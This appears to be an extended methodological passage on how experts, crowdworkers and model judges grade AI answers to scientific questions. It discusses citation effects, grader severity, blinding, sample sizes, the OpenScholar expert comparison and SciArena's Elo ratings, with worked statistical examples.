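Citations can also influence graders who never open them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examines how citations affect people's and model judges' choices between two answers to a scientific question. It uses researchers' choices, 12,249 from SciArena (a collection of side-by-side comparisons) and 169 from ResearchQA. Four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic-70B) judged the same pairs, with the answers shown in both orders. People could look at the cited sources, but the models saw only the answers.

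The researchers measured the number of citations in each answer and their diversity, which is low when an answer keeps citing the same source:

diversity = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. Four citations have a diversity of 0 if they all go to one paper, 0.81 if three go to one paper and one to another, and 2 if each goes to a different paper. ResearchQA also counted mismatches, such as a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list.

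The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of winning when the difference between the two answers on a feature grows by one standard deviation. The estimates hold the answer's length and amount of unique content constant.

| Feature | People, SciArena | Model judges, SciArena | People, ResearchQA | Model judges, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +11.7 | +7.8 for Llama, +8.8 for Gemma, unclear for the others |
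| More citations | −3.5 | −12.8 for Skywork, −2.1 for Llama, unclear for the others | −6.5 | no clear effect |
| More mismatches | not measured | not measured | −10.1 | no clear effect |

People preferred answers that drew on more sources but had fewer citations overall. The effects were small on SciArena and larger on ResearchQA, but the ResearchQA estimates are less certain because they come from only 169 pairs. These are correlations, so they can't show that adding a source would win votes. Answers with varied sources may be better in ways that length and unique content don't measure.

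The researchers also damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing its text. Shuffling the words in each title or changing the publication years made all four judges less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses between references lowered that likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was clear for just two of the judges. For a reader who clicks the links, swapped addresses are the most harmful of these changes because each link leads to the wrong paper.

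The judges also penalized wrong past years more than impossible future ones. A random past year may make a recent paper look old, so the judges could have been reacting to its apparent age rather than noticing an error. Hou and colleagues recommend giving model judges access to the cited documents. Access may not be enough for human graders, since only one of the ten experts in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study set out to check whether the citations were correct.

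## Experts as graders: scales, blinding and sample size

The average score an expert panel gives depends on the quality of the answers, but also on which questions the researchers asked, how strict each expert was, and what the experts could guess about who wrote the answers.

### Sixteen experts, five models, ten questions

Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues (2025), in *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models*, compared five models that were free to use in August 2024. They wrote ten questions about extracting useful compounds from agricultural byproducts, the parts of a crop left over after processing. The questions range from what these byproducts are to how their quality affects the yield. One is directly about the challenges, so the answers to it can't show whether a model would mention them unprompted.

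The researchers collected 306 articles and used their abstracts for retrieval. Each model expanded every question into a broader search, which a program used to pick relevant abstracts for the prompt. The model then answered each question once, in a new chat. Since each model's search affected which abstracts it received, the grades reflect the searches as well as the writing.

Sixteen experts from seven countries graded the answers from 0 to 10, using a rubric that defined accuracy, depth, relevance and clarity. They didn't know which model had written which answers, and all the answers had the same format.

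| Model | Mean grade | Standard deviation | p-value against Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.41 | 1.53 | |
| Gemini | 7.73 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 7.60 | 1.55 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.36 or 7.15 | 1.51 | under 0.01 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.15 or 7.36 | 1.66 | under 0.01 |

The last two means are uncertain because the article's text gives Llama 7.36 and Mistral 7.15, while its table gives the reverse.

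The p-values come from the Friedman test, which uses only the order in which each expert ranks the models. With n experts and k models, the test statistic is

Q = 12n / (k(k + 1)) × [(r₁ − (k + 1)/2)² + … + (rₖ − (k + 1)/2)²]

where rⱼ is model j's average rank. If the experts had no shared preference, all five average ranks would be close to 3 and Q would be small. Suppose that the average ranks were 1.9, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5 and 3.7. Q would then be 6.4 × 2.0 = 12.8, which is above the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. Further tests then compare the models in pairs.

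Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that Claude and Gemini outperformed the other models, but their tests support this only for Claude. Their table marks Gemini as not significantly different from any of the other four.

ChatGPT's grade fell sharply on question 9, which asked for a case study of a successful extraction. ChatGPT summarized the literature but gave no concrete example. A three-point drop on one question would lower a ten-question average by 0.3, more than twice the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini. The experts may have been right to mark the answer down, but a different set of ten questions might not have included one that ChatGPT answered so poorly.

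### Why the researchers chose this design

All 16 graders were co-authors of the article. Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues don't consider this a conflict of interest, because the graders worked independently and didn't know which model had written each answer. According to one passage in the article, only the first author knew; according to another, all the authors who didn't grade knew. Since the article has 18 authors, that was two people at most. None of the models belonged to the team, and the graders had no answer of their own to defend, unlike the researchers who judged models against their own review of actinium-225. Using co-authors is therefore a fairly small weakness, although Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues recommend repeating the study with independent graders.

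The lack of a human-written answer is more serious because, as in the superconductivity study, nobody knows what a specialist would have scored, so a mean of 8.41 is hard to interpret. The experts also knew that every answer came from a model. Before grading, five of the 16 had rated AI tools as minimally useful and two as extremely useful, and such opinions could raise or lower all the grades. They would affect the ranking less, because the same experts graded all five models.

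The researchers held no calibration session, in which graders mark a few sample answers and discuss their differences, as they wanted to keep the natural variety of scientific opinion. That is reasonable, but the article doesn't report how closely the experts agreed, so readers can't tell how much their opinions varied. It also combines the four criteria into one grade and doesn't show whether Claude led on accuracy, clarity or something else. The researchers chose averages for ease of interpretation and acknowledge that medians or full distributions would add information.

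Each model answered each question only once, so a single lucky or unlucky answer determines its score on that question. The researchers also regret that they couldn't change settings such as temperature (the randomness of the wording) in the free versions. This matters less than they suggest. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study.

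The topic was narrow because the researchers chose one they knew well. They call their conclusions preliminary and don't assume that Claude would lead in other fields.

### Why 160 ratings aren't 160 pieces of evidence

Sixteen experts grading ten answers give each model 160 ratings, all on the same ten questions. Adding experts improves the estimate of how the models compare on those questions, but it can't show how they would compare on others.

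A constructed case shows how much this matters. Sixteen graders each rate two models' answers to ten questions. The true difference between the models varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. One grader's estimate of the difference on one question also has random noise, with a standard deviation of 1.5. For Q questions and G graders, the standard error of the average difference (its typical error due to chance) is

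SE = √(1.0²/Q + 1.5²/(Q × G)) = √(1.0²/10 + 1.5²/160) = 0.34

Treating the 160 ratings as independent and counting only the rating noise would give a standard error of 1.5/√160, or 0.12. If one model leads by 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.27 to 0.73, which looks like a clear win. With the correct standard error, it runs from −0.16 to 1.16, so the other model could still be better.

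Even 1,000 graders would lower the standard error only to 0.32, because the first term under the square root depends only on the number of questions. Forty questions with four graders each would also take 160 ratings, but the standard error would be 0.20. With 160 questions and one grader each, it would be 0.14. An analyst who calculated the standard error directly from the spread of the original 160 ratings would also get 0.14, but that calculation wrongly assumes that every rating concerns a different question.

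Real evaluations also understate their standard errors. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for the shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

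Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues probably avoided the worst version of this mistake. They chose the Friedman test because the same panel graded every model, which suggests that they gave the test one ranking per expert rather than 160 separate ratings. The p-value of 0.38 for Gemini fits this, since 160 independent ratings would probably have made a gap of 0.68 points look highly significant. But such a test shows only that similar experts would tend to prefer Claude's answers on these ten questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes mixed-effects models, which can also account for variation between groups of related questions.

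### Harsh graders

Some graders are stricter than others, a difference known as severity. When every expert grades every model, as in the byproducts study, a harsh expert lowers every model's scores by about the same amount, so the ranking hardly changes. Severity matters more when graders see different answers. Suppose models A and B each give ten equally good answers. A grader who marks one point too low grades eight of A's answers and two of B's, and a fair grader grades the rest. A loses 0.8 points on average and B loses 0.2, so B appears 0.6 points better. The life-cycle assessment study was vulnerable to this because most answers had only one reviewer.

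Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, examined the grades that 15 trained people gave to news summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Three graders were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe graders also tended to use only the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad answers look more alike.

The researchers adjusted for these habits with a many-facet Rasch model:

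log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side compares a summary's chance of getting grade k with its chance of getting the grade just below. The comparison depends on the summary's quality (θ), the difficulty of the criterion (δ), the grader's severity (ρ) and how readily that grader moves up to grade k (τₖ). The method works only if the graders' assignments overlap, because otherwise a harsh grader of good summaries looks the same as a fair grader of poor ones.

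After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of the human-written summaries and the model that had led on raw averages. The new ranking is weak evidence of which model was best, because many summaries had only one grader. The researchers also fitted the equation to each model's summaries separately, so the adjusted scores may not share exactly the same scale. Still, the change in order shows that a ranking can depend on how researchers treat graders' severity.

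How strict a grader is seems to matter less when the grader answers specific yes-or-no questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a rubric criterion. Differences in how strict the physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation.

Researchers can also report each grader's results separately. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) does this for four raters who compared AI and human consultations on simulated cases. All four rated the AI higher, but its lead ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points, so the direction of the result was much more certain than its size.

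### When one quality colours the others

A halo effect occurs when a grader's good or bad impression of one quality influences their grades for other qualities. For example, an expert who likes an answer's clarity may give it a high mark for accuracy without checking the facts.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed crowdworkers some answers next to the wrong request. The crowdworkers correctly rated these answers as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, although neither problem depends on the request. The researchers also told models to write either assertively or cautiously. Judging by the researchers' own checks, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Experts might be less easily misled, although specialists also missed many of the errors planted in research reports.

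Length may have a similar effect. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated the explanations that forecasters gave for their predictions. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), but at only 0.07 with forecast accuracy.

Grades for different qualities of an answer can be correlated without a halo effect, because a good writer may be both clear and accurate. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the grades for different qualities of a summary had an average correlation of 0.54 among crowdworkers and 0.44 among experts, some of which may reflect real quality. A better test is to plant a fault, such as a false number in a clear answer. If there is no halo effect, only the accuracy grade should fall.

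### Fatigue, order and recognizable style

Each expert in the byproducts study had 50 answers to grade. Fatigue is a concern, but there is little direct evidence of how it changes grades. The scientists who used an error checklist found it tiring. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers only two answers at a time because they expected five to be too demanding. Neither study measured the effect on the grades. Researchers could measure it by having experts grade a few answers near the start and the same answers again near the end.

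Order can also matter because an answer may look better after a poor one. Hosking and colleagues report a similar priming effect, in which what people have already seen influences their ratings. Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues grouped each model's ten answers into an "exam" and numbered the five exams at random. This prevents a deliberate choice of order, but if all 16 experts followed the numbers, they all graded the same model last. Five different orders could place each model in each position once, and with 15 experts, three could use each order.

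When the answers are grouped by model, a strong first answer may also raise the grades for the other nine, and an expert who recognizes the model from one answer knows that it wrote all ten. Mixing the models' answers within each question would reduce both problems.

Blinding often fails because graders recognize a language model's style. In *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) showed seven participants human and ChatGPT answers to 40 programming questions. The participants correctly identified the ChatGPT answer for 86% of the questions. One found ChatGPT's answers unemotional, and another noticed that they were complete and included redundant details.

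Rewording the answers may not hide their source. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to sort 300 articles into human-written and AI-generated in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models misclassified only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been reworded to avoid detection. In both studies, people had to tell humans from models. Telling one model from another, as the experts in the byproducts study would have had to do, may be harder.

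Researchers can check their blinding by asking graders to guess the source of each answer after grading it. A correct guess doesn't prove bias. In the programming study, participants found factual errors in 27% of ChatGPT's answers and 2% of the human ones, so the errors could have revealed which answers were ChatGPT's. Researchers can learn more by comparing the grades given by people who guessed right with those given by people who guessed wrong.

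### Noise or a real dispute?

If one expert gives an answer a 3 and another gives it a 9, the average of 6 describes neither opinion. One of them may have misread the answer, or they may disagree about the science. For example, two physicists who favour different explanations of superconductivity in cuprates might grade an answer differently even if both read it carefully.

When two experts grade an answer differently, one way to find out why is to have each of them grade it again a few weeks later. If either grade changes, the difference is at least partly noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked twice at borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If both experts repeat their original grades, the disagreement is stable, but one may simply grade more strictly, or they may have different priorities. The disagreement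 reflects a scientific dispute if they justify their grades with conflicting evidence or rival theories.

Experts may also disagree because a question is badly written. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Medical uncertainty therefore made almost no difference, perhaps because physicians could agree that a good answer should acknowledge it. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions would remove only part of it.

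Calibration sessions can reduce noise without suppressing scientific disputes if the graders discuss only how to use the scale. For example, they might agree that an answer with one serious error can't score above 5, but they wouldn't try to settle which theory is right. This would have preserved most of the variety that Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues wanted. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts' scores for the same AI-written research plan differed more than the two systems' average scores did. The researchers recommend rater training, more experts and separate scores for qualities such as factual correctness.

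A measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa also depends on which answers the graders see. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), graders agreed more when the researchers limited the comparison to very different systems. Low agreement may therefore mean that the answers are almost equally good, not that the graders are careless.

### How many questions, answers and graders?

The right numbers depend on the smallest gap the researchers want to detect. Adapted to ratings, Miller's formula for the number of questions is

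n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_q² + σ_r²/m) / d²

Here d is the gap, m is the number of graders per question, σ_q is the standard deviation of the true difference across questions, and σ_r is the standard deviation of the rating noise. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. With the constructed values of 1.0 and 1.5, detecting a gap of 0.5 points would take:

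| Graders per question | Questions needed | Ratings of each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 102 | 102 |
| 2 | about 67 | 134 |
| 16 | about 36 | 576 |

Using one grader per question requires the fewest ratings, but two is usually better because it lets the study measure disagreement between graders. With only ten questions and 16 graders, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.95 points or more.

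A study with few graders per question still needs a fairly large panel, because each grader may consistently favour one model's style. If these preferences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, they add 0.8² divided by the total number of graders to the squared standard error. The designs below all use 160 ratings of each model.

| Questions | Graders in total | Graders per question | Standard error |
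|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 16 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 16 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |

The best of these designs divides 80 questions among 16 graders, with some questions assigned to more than one grader. Each grader should rate both models' answers to a question, so that the grader's severity cancels out when the models are compared.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, recommend more graders per item instead. They studied judgments of whether online comments and chatbot conversations were toxic, offensive or unsafe, on which people's opinions differ widely. When they measured how well a model reproduced the range of opinions, 40 or more graders per item often worked best. When they used only the majority label, one grader per item was sometimes enough. Grading technical answers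 is closer to the majority-label case, unless the aim is to map a scientific dispute. Pandita, Welty and colleagues also found that results looked too certain when the analysis ignored repeated grading by the same people. For one set of comments, accounting for this repetition raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

Asking a model the same question several times helps when its answers vary a lot between attempts, but adding new questions usually helps more. In the constructed case, suppose that 0.36 of the variance of 1.0 comes from chance differences between attempts and 0.64 from real differences between questions. Ignoring rating noise, the variance of the mean is 0.100 for ten questions with one attempt each. A second attempt at each question lowers it to (0.64 + 0.36/2)/10 = 0.082, while 20 questions with one attempt each lower it to 0.050. Repeats are most useful when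 good questions are scarce or when readers want to know how consistent a model is. The analysis must keep repeated answers to the same question grouped. The model-comparison package *evalci* (2026) does this by resampling whole groups instead of single answers.

Nobody knows these standard deviations in advance, so researchers should run a pilot. A pilot with twenty questions, two attempts per model and three graders per answer would give rough estimates of all of them, although one this small can easily underestimate the number of questions needed.

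## Side-by-side preference between model and expert answers

The experts who graded answers about superconductivity and agricultural byproducts saw only answers from models. A direct way to compare a model with a specialist is to show another specialist both answers and ask which is better. Asai and colleagues did this with OpenScholar, their system for answering questions from retrieved papers. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in February 2026.

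### How the experts wrote and judged the answers

The test used ScholarQA-Multi, a set of 108 questions with expert answers in computer science, physics and biomedicine. Twelve PhD students and postdocs wrote the questions and answers. All had at least three years of research experience and had published several papers. They could use general and academic search engines but no language models. Writing an answer took 56 minutes on average, and more than an hour in some fields, such as physics.

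The writers also had to copy the passage that supported each citation and record the paper's title, identifier and link, which a specialist answering a colleague wouldn't do. The instructions set no target length. The answers are therefore careful work by early-career researchers who had no reason to think a longer answer would do better.

Three systems from 2024 answered the same questions: GPT-4o without retrieval, OpenScholar using GPT-4o, and OpenScholar-8B, which uses a much smaller model. Sixteen experts, including the 12 who had written the human answers, served as graders, but none judged answers to a question they had written. For each comparison, a grader read one model answer and the expert answer, scored both on several criteria, and then chose the one they preferred or called a tie. Each comparison took about five minutes.

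One to three experts judged each pair. Asai and colleagues collected a little over 400 evaluations of 324 pairs (108 questions for each of three systems), so most pairs probably had only one grader. Agreement between graders was 0.68. If that is the raw share of matching verdicts, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.46 for a comparison with OpenScholar-8B's mix of wins, ties and losses.

In one example, graders compared answers to a physics question about how to cool the motion of levitated nanoparticles, which are tiny beads held up by laser light. Cooling here means slowing the movement of the whole bead. The expert described three methods and noted that two of them have reached the quantum ground state, the lowest energy a bead can have. OpenScholar with GPT-4o also described three methods and included drawbacks, such as the need to position the bead precisely, whereas the expert mentioned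 none. But for cooling with an optical cavity, it gave only temperatures in the millikelvin range and left out the ground state.

The expert wrote that the laser is "red-detuned" from the cavity, and the model wrote that the cavity is "blue-detuned". Both mean that the laser has a lower frequency than the cavity, but a grader from another branch of physics might think the answers contradict each other and that one of them is a mistake.

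### Wins, ties and losses

The first three columns of figures are the published results. The last two leave out ties and count each question once.

| System | Wins against the expert | Ties | Losses | Wins among decided cases | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 37% | 27% to 47% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 58% | 48% to 68% |
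| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 75% | 67% to 84% |

For OpenScholar-8B, the win rate without ties is 50.8/(50.8 + 36.9), or 0.58. About 88% of the 108 questions had a winner, which leaves roughly 95. The standard error is then

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 95) = 0.051

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Each question counts once, however many experts judged it, because extra graders don't add questions.

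OpenScholar with GPT-4o clearly beat these experts, while GPT-4o alone clearly lost to them. The result for OpenScholar-8B is less certain because its interval includes 50%.

Publicity about the study obscured this. University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) says that the scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time. They preferred the expert's answer 37% of the time, but a reader could easily assume the figure was 49%. The headline of Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) overstates OpenScholar's advantage if it refers to the 8B system. A press release from Nature Asia (2026) gives a single range for both versions, saying that their answers were more helpful than the experts' about 50% to 70% of the time.

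### How OpenScholar-8B won with lower marks

Graders also scored each answer from 1 to 5 on three criteria and rated its usefulness. The figures in brackets show how far the model's answers scored above or below the human answers they were compared with.

| System | Coverage | Organization | Relevance | Share rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 4.06 (−0.2) | 4.63 (+0.4) | 4.50 (−0.1) | 69.7% (−13.9) |
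| OpenScholar-8B | 4.30 (+0.7) | 3.82 (−0.3) | 4.00 (−0.4) | 72.1% (+8.7) |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 4.38 (+0.9) | 4.47 (+0.8) | 4.30 (0.0) | 80.0% (+22.5) |

OpenScholar-8B's answers covered more than the experts' but were less organized and strayed from the question more often. Averaged across these three criteria, the two sets of answers scored the same. Graders still preferred the model's answers more often than the experts', which suggests that coverage mattered more to them than the other two criteria. Answers from GPT-4o without retrieval were better organized than the experts' but covered slightly less, and they usually lost.

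Graders had no list of expected points, so they scored coverage on their impression of breadth and depth together. The top mark required a diverse range of papers and important points that the question hadn't explicitly asked for. This criterion suited OpenScholar-8B well because it cited about 22 papers per answer, compared with six for the experts.

The graders' written comments only modestly support the idea that coverage decided the result. Asai and colleagues read 59 comments and found that 29% mentioned coverage, 23% relevance, 12% organization and 9% citations. Coverage led relevance by only three or four comments. The comments also came from a mixture of comparisons, so they don't show what decided the ones with OpenScholar-8B in particular.

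### Did the longer answer win because it was longer?

OpenScholar's answers were much longer than the experts'. According to Times Higher Education, the *Nature* article gives average lengths of 1,447 and 706 words for the two OpenScholar versions and 424 for the experts. The preprint's figures are lower, at 716 words for OpenScholar with GPT-4o, 579 for OpenScholar-8B and 290 for the experts. The two sets don't differ by a constant factor, so a change of unit can't explain the discrepancy.

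Length is a serious alternative explanation for the win rate because the two rise together. In the preprint, GPT-4o without retrieval averaged 281 words, almost the same as the experts, and lost to them. With OpenScholar's retrieval and revision steps, the same model wrote two and a half times as much and beat the experts. Either the retrieved papers or the extra words could explain the improvement.

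To test whether length affected the experts' preferences, Asai and colleagues took 50 questions at random and prompted GPT-4o to condense the OpenScholar answers to under 300 words. The shortened answers averaged 333 words, still about 15% longer than the experts' answers. Experts preferred the shortened answer or called a tie for 75% of the questions, compared with 76.8% for the full-length answers.

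Short answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o won or tied against the experts' answers 75% of the time, which is good evidence that it didn't need long answers to match the experts. That figure doesn't separate wins from ties. If ties were as rare as before, about 68% were wins. If a quarter of the comparisons were ties, only half were wins, but the model would still have won twice as often as it lost.

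The control also didn't include OpenScholar-8B, whose narrower lead could depend more on length. It also didn't compare answers written to the same limit, because the model wrote a long answer and then chose what to keep, while the experts didn't select from a longer draft. Experts might also produce better short answers if they wrote 700 words and cut them to 300. Another useful test would ask experts for 700-word answers, since graders often said that both the shortened answers and the human ones needed more detail.

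Researchers can also adjust for length statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates how the difference in length between two answers affects a model judge's choices, then predicts what the judge would choose if the lengths were equal. This adjustment raised the rank correlation with a large public ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. But it can also remove real differences in quality, such as when one answer is longer because it explains three additional obstacles to making a battery.

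### SciArena's votes between models

A side-by-side test with an expert answer requires an expert to spend an hour writing it. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this work by comparing models only with each other. Researchers submitted their own questions to a website, read two answers from unnamed models and voted. By January 2026 the site had 47 models and 20,832 votes. According to an update to Ai2's *SciArena* (2025), the interactive site closed in July 2026, but the data remain available.

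Unlike the OpenScholar test, SciArena gave both models the same material with each question, up to 30 relevant passages and abstracts found by a search system. It also asked for plain text and put the citations in a uniform style. A win therefore mostly reflects how well a model selected, combined and explained the material, not how well it searched.

The main group of voters was 102 researchers, nearly all graduate students, who had each published at least two papers and completed an hour of training. About a third of the questions asked for an explanation of a concept, and 23% asked directly about challenges or limitations, so votes on that 23% don't test whether a model would raise them unprompted.

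Zhao and colleagues checked 400 votes in two ways. A second expert from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time (kappa 0.76). Voters who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their earlier vote 94% of the time (kappa 0.91). Most disagreement between experts therefore seems to come from stable differences in what they know or value rather than careless voting.

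Voters could also say that both answers were bad, which they did in 587 cases (2.8%). This option is useful because a forced choice between two poor answers would count as a win for one of them. But the comparison included no human answers, so the votes can't show whether even the best model wrote as well as a specialist.

### Turning votes into ratings

With 47 models there are 1,081 possible pairs, or about 19 votes per pair. That is too few to compare every pair directly, so SciArena used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single strength, β. The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

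P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

A computer program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A wins 60 votes to 40 against B, and B wins 67 to 33 against C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and about 2 to 1. The model multiplies these to predict odds of about 3 to 1 for A against C, a win rate of about 75%, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

SciArena reports the strengths as Elo ratings, a scale that chess players use:

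P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

In January 2026, OpenAI's o3 had the highest rating, at 1151.4 points, and Claude 4 Opus had 1071.7. The gap of about 80 points implies a 61% win rate for o3 against Claude 4 Opus (1/(1 + 10^−0.2)), with a tie counted as half a win for each model. o3 was 322 points ahead of Llama 4 Scout, the lowest-rated model on the published list, which implies a win rate of 86%.

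Claude 4.1 Opus ranked second, 25 Elo points behind o3, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54% for o3. But Claude 4.1 Opus had taken part in only 341 comparisons. For a win rate based on that many votes, the margin of error from chance alone is about five percentage points, or roughly 37 Elo points, so a 25-point gap left the order of the top two uncertain.

### What the voters favoured

The same method can estimate how far voters favoured features such as length. LMSYS (2024), which ran a general-purpose voting site called Chatbot Arena, explains that the analyst adds the normalized difference in length between the two answers to the equation:

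P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ + γz))

Here z is the normalized difference and γ is its coefficient. A positive γ means that voters tended to choose the answer with more of the feature, after accounting for the strengths of the two models. For two equally strong models, one unit of z changes the chance of winning from 50% to 1/(1 + e^−γ).

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes similar estimates from about 12,000 votes by members of the public on models that search the web. The voters asked about topics such as technology products, markets and entertainment. Each percentage in the table is an answer's chance of winning when it is one unit ahead.

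| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 (53.5%) | 0.334 (58.3%) |
| Number of citations | 0.039 (51.0%) | 0.209 (55.2%) |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.155 (53.9%) | 0.29 (57.2%) |
| Irrelevant citations | −0.154 (46.2%), counted together with contradicting ones | 0.27 (56.7%) |
| Citations that contradict the claim | counted in the row above | no clear effect |

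Longer answers tended to win on both sites, but the length coefficient was less than half as large among SciArena's researchers as on Search Arena. The kinds of question asked may partly explain the difference. For simple factual questions on Search Arena, the coefficient was 0.156, close to SciArena's. The size of one unit of length also depends on how much the answers on each site vary, so the coefficients' signs are safer to compare than their exact sizes.

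The clearest difference is that researchers tended to reject answers with more irrelevant citations, while the public tended to choose them almost as strongly as answers with more supporting citations. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that their voters paid attention to whether the sources fit the claims. This is plausible because researchers are more likely to know the papers. But SciArena's category of irrelevant citations also includes ones that contradict the claim, and a language model sorted the citations on both sites.

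Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may sway the public. Alternatively, long answers contain more citations of every kind, so the number of irrelevant citations may partly reflect length or detail. All these estimates are correlations. Hou and colleagues, who studied the same SciArena votes, found a slightly negative association between preference and the number of citations after controlling for length and unique content.

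When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for answer length, number of citations and type of source all at once, the models' ratings moved closer together. The adjusted ratings aren't necessarily fairer, since these features may correlate with accuracy and coverage. Publishing both sets of ratings lets readers see how much of a model's lead depends on the adjustment.

### What a preference says about truth

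A preference shows which answer a reader found more useful after however much checking they did. It is evidence that the answer is true only if the reader notices false claims and lets them affect the choice. None of OpenScholar's grading criteria directly measured whether the claims were true, and five minutes is too short to check several hundred words against their sources. Experts can recognize some mistakes immediately, but specialists in Huang and colleagues' study missed many planted errors even when their only task was to check claims.

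A quick reading may not be enough to judge an answer on SciArena. One question was whether researchers expand existing partnerships or form new ones in exceptional circumstances such as a pandemic. Llama 4 Scout's answer was that they tend to expand existing ones, with a citation to a study of collaboration. But the study was based on interviews with emergency managers, not researchers, about handling hurricanes during the pandemic, and it described both existing and new partners. The sentence reads well and the source is real, so a voter would probably have to open the study, or already know it, to notice the problem.

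Graders can also prefer answers with weaker citation support. OpenScholar with GPT-4o won far more often than OpenScholar-8B, yet on an automatic check its citations supported 37% of the statements that needed support, compared with 43% for OpenScholar-8B and 42% for the experts. Graders may have had good reasons to prefer its clearer and fuller answers, but better citation support doesn't appear to explain the preference.

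Miroyan and colleagues explicitly distinguish the preferred answer from the correct one. On Search Arena, the person who asked the question also voted, and only that person knew exactly what they wanted. Three experts reviewed 100 cases and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from voters' mistakes, but some probably comes from the experts not knowing what the person needed.

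### Why beating the same expert doesn't rank two models

OpenScholar's graders compared answers from the GPT-4o and 8B versions with the same expert answers, but never directly with each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the versions' win rates against the experts imply that the GPT-4o version would beat the 8B version in about 69% of comparisons that don't end in a tie. This prediction could be wrong because a win rate doesn't record how large each win was.

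In this constructed example, a grader scores answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10 and always prefers the higher score.

| Questions | Expert | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 45 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 46 to 70 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 71 to 100 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Y beats X on 55 of the 100 questions and has a much higher average score, 6.75 against 4.8. X seems better when each model is compared only with the expert, because it beats the expert on 70 questions and Y does so on only 55. But X wins narrowly and loses badly, so its average is lower than even the expert's.

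Graders' ratings of an expert answer may depend on the model answer shown beside it. In the OpenScholar test, subtracting the published differences from each model's usefulness figure gives the share of human answers that graders rated useful. That share was 83.6% beside GPT-4o's answers, 63.4% beside OpenScholar-8B's and 57.5% beside those from OpenScholar with GPT-4o. The human answers came from the same set of 108, so they probably looked worse next to fuller answers, though different graders or a different selection of questions could explain some of the drop.

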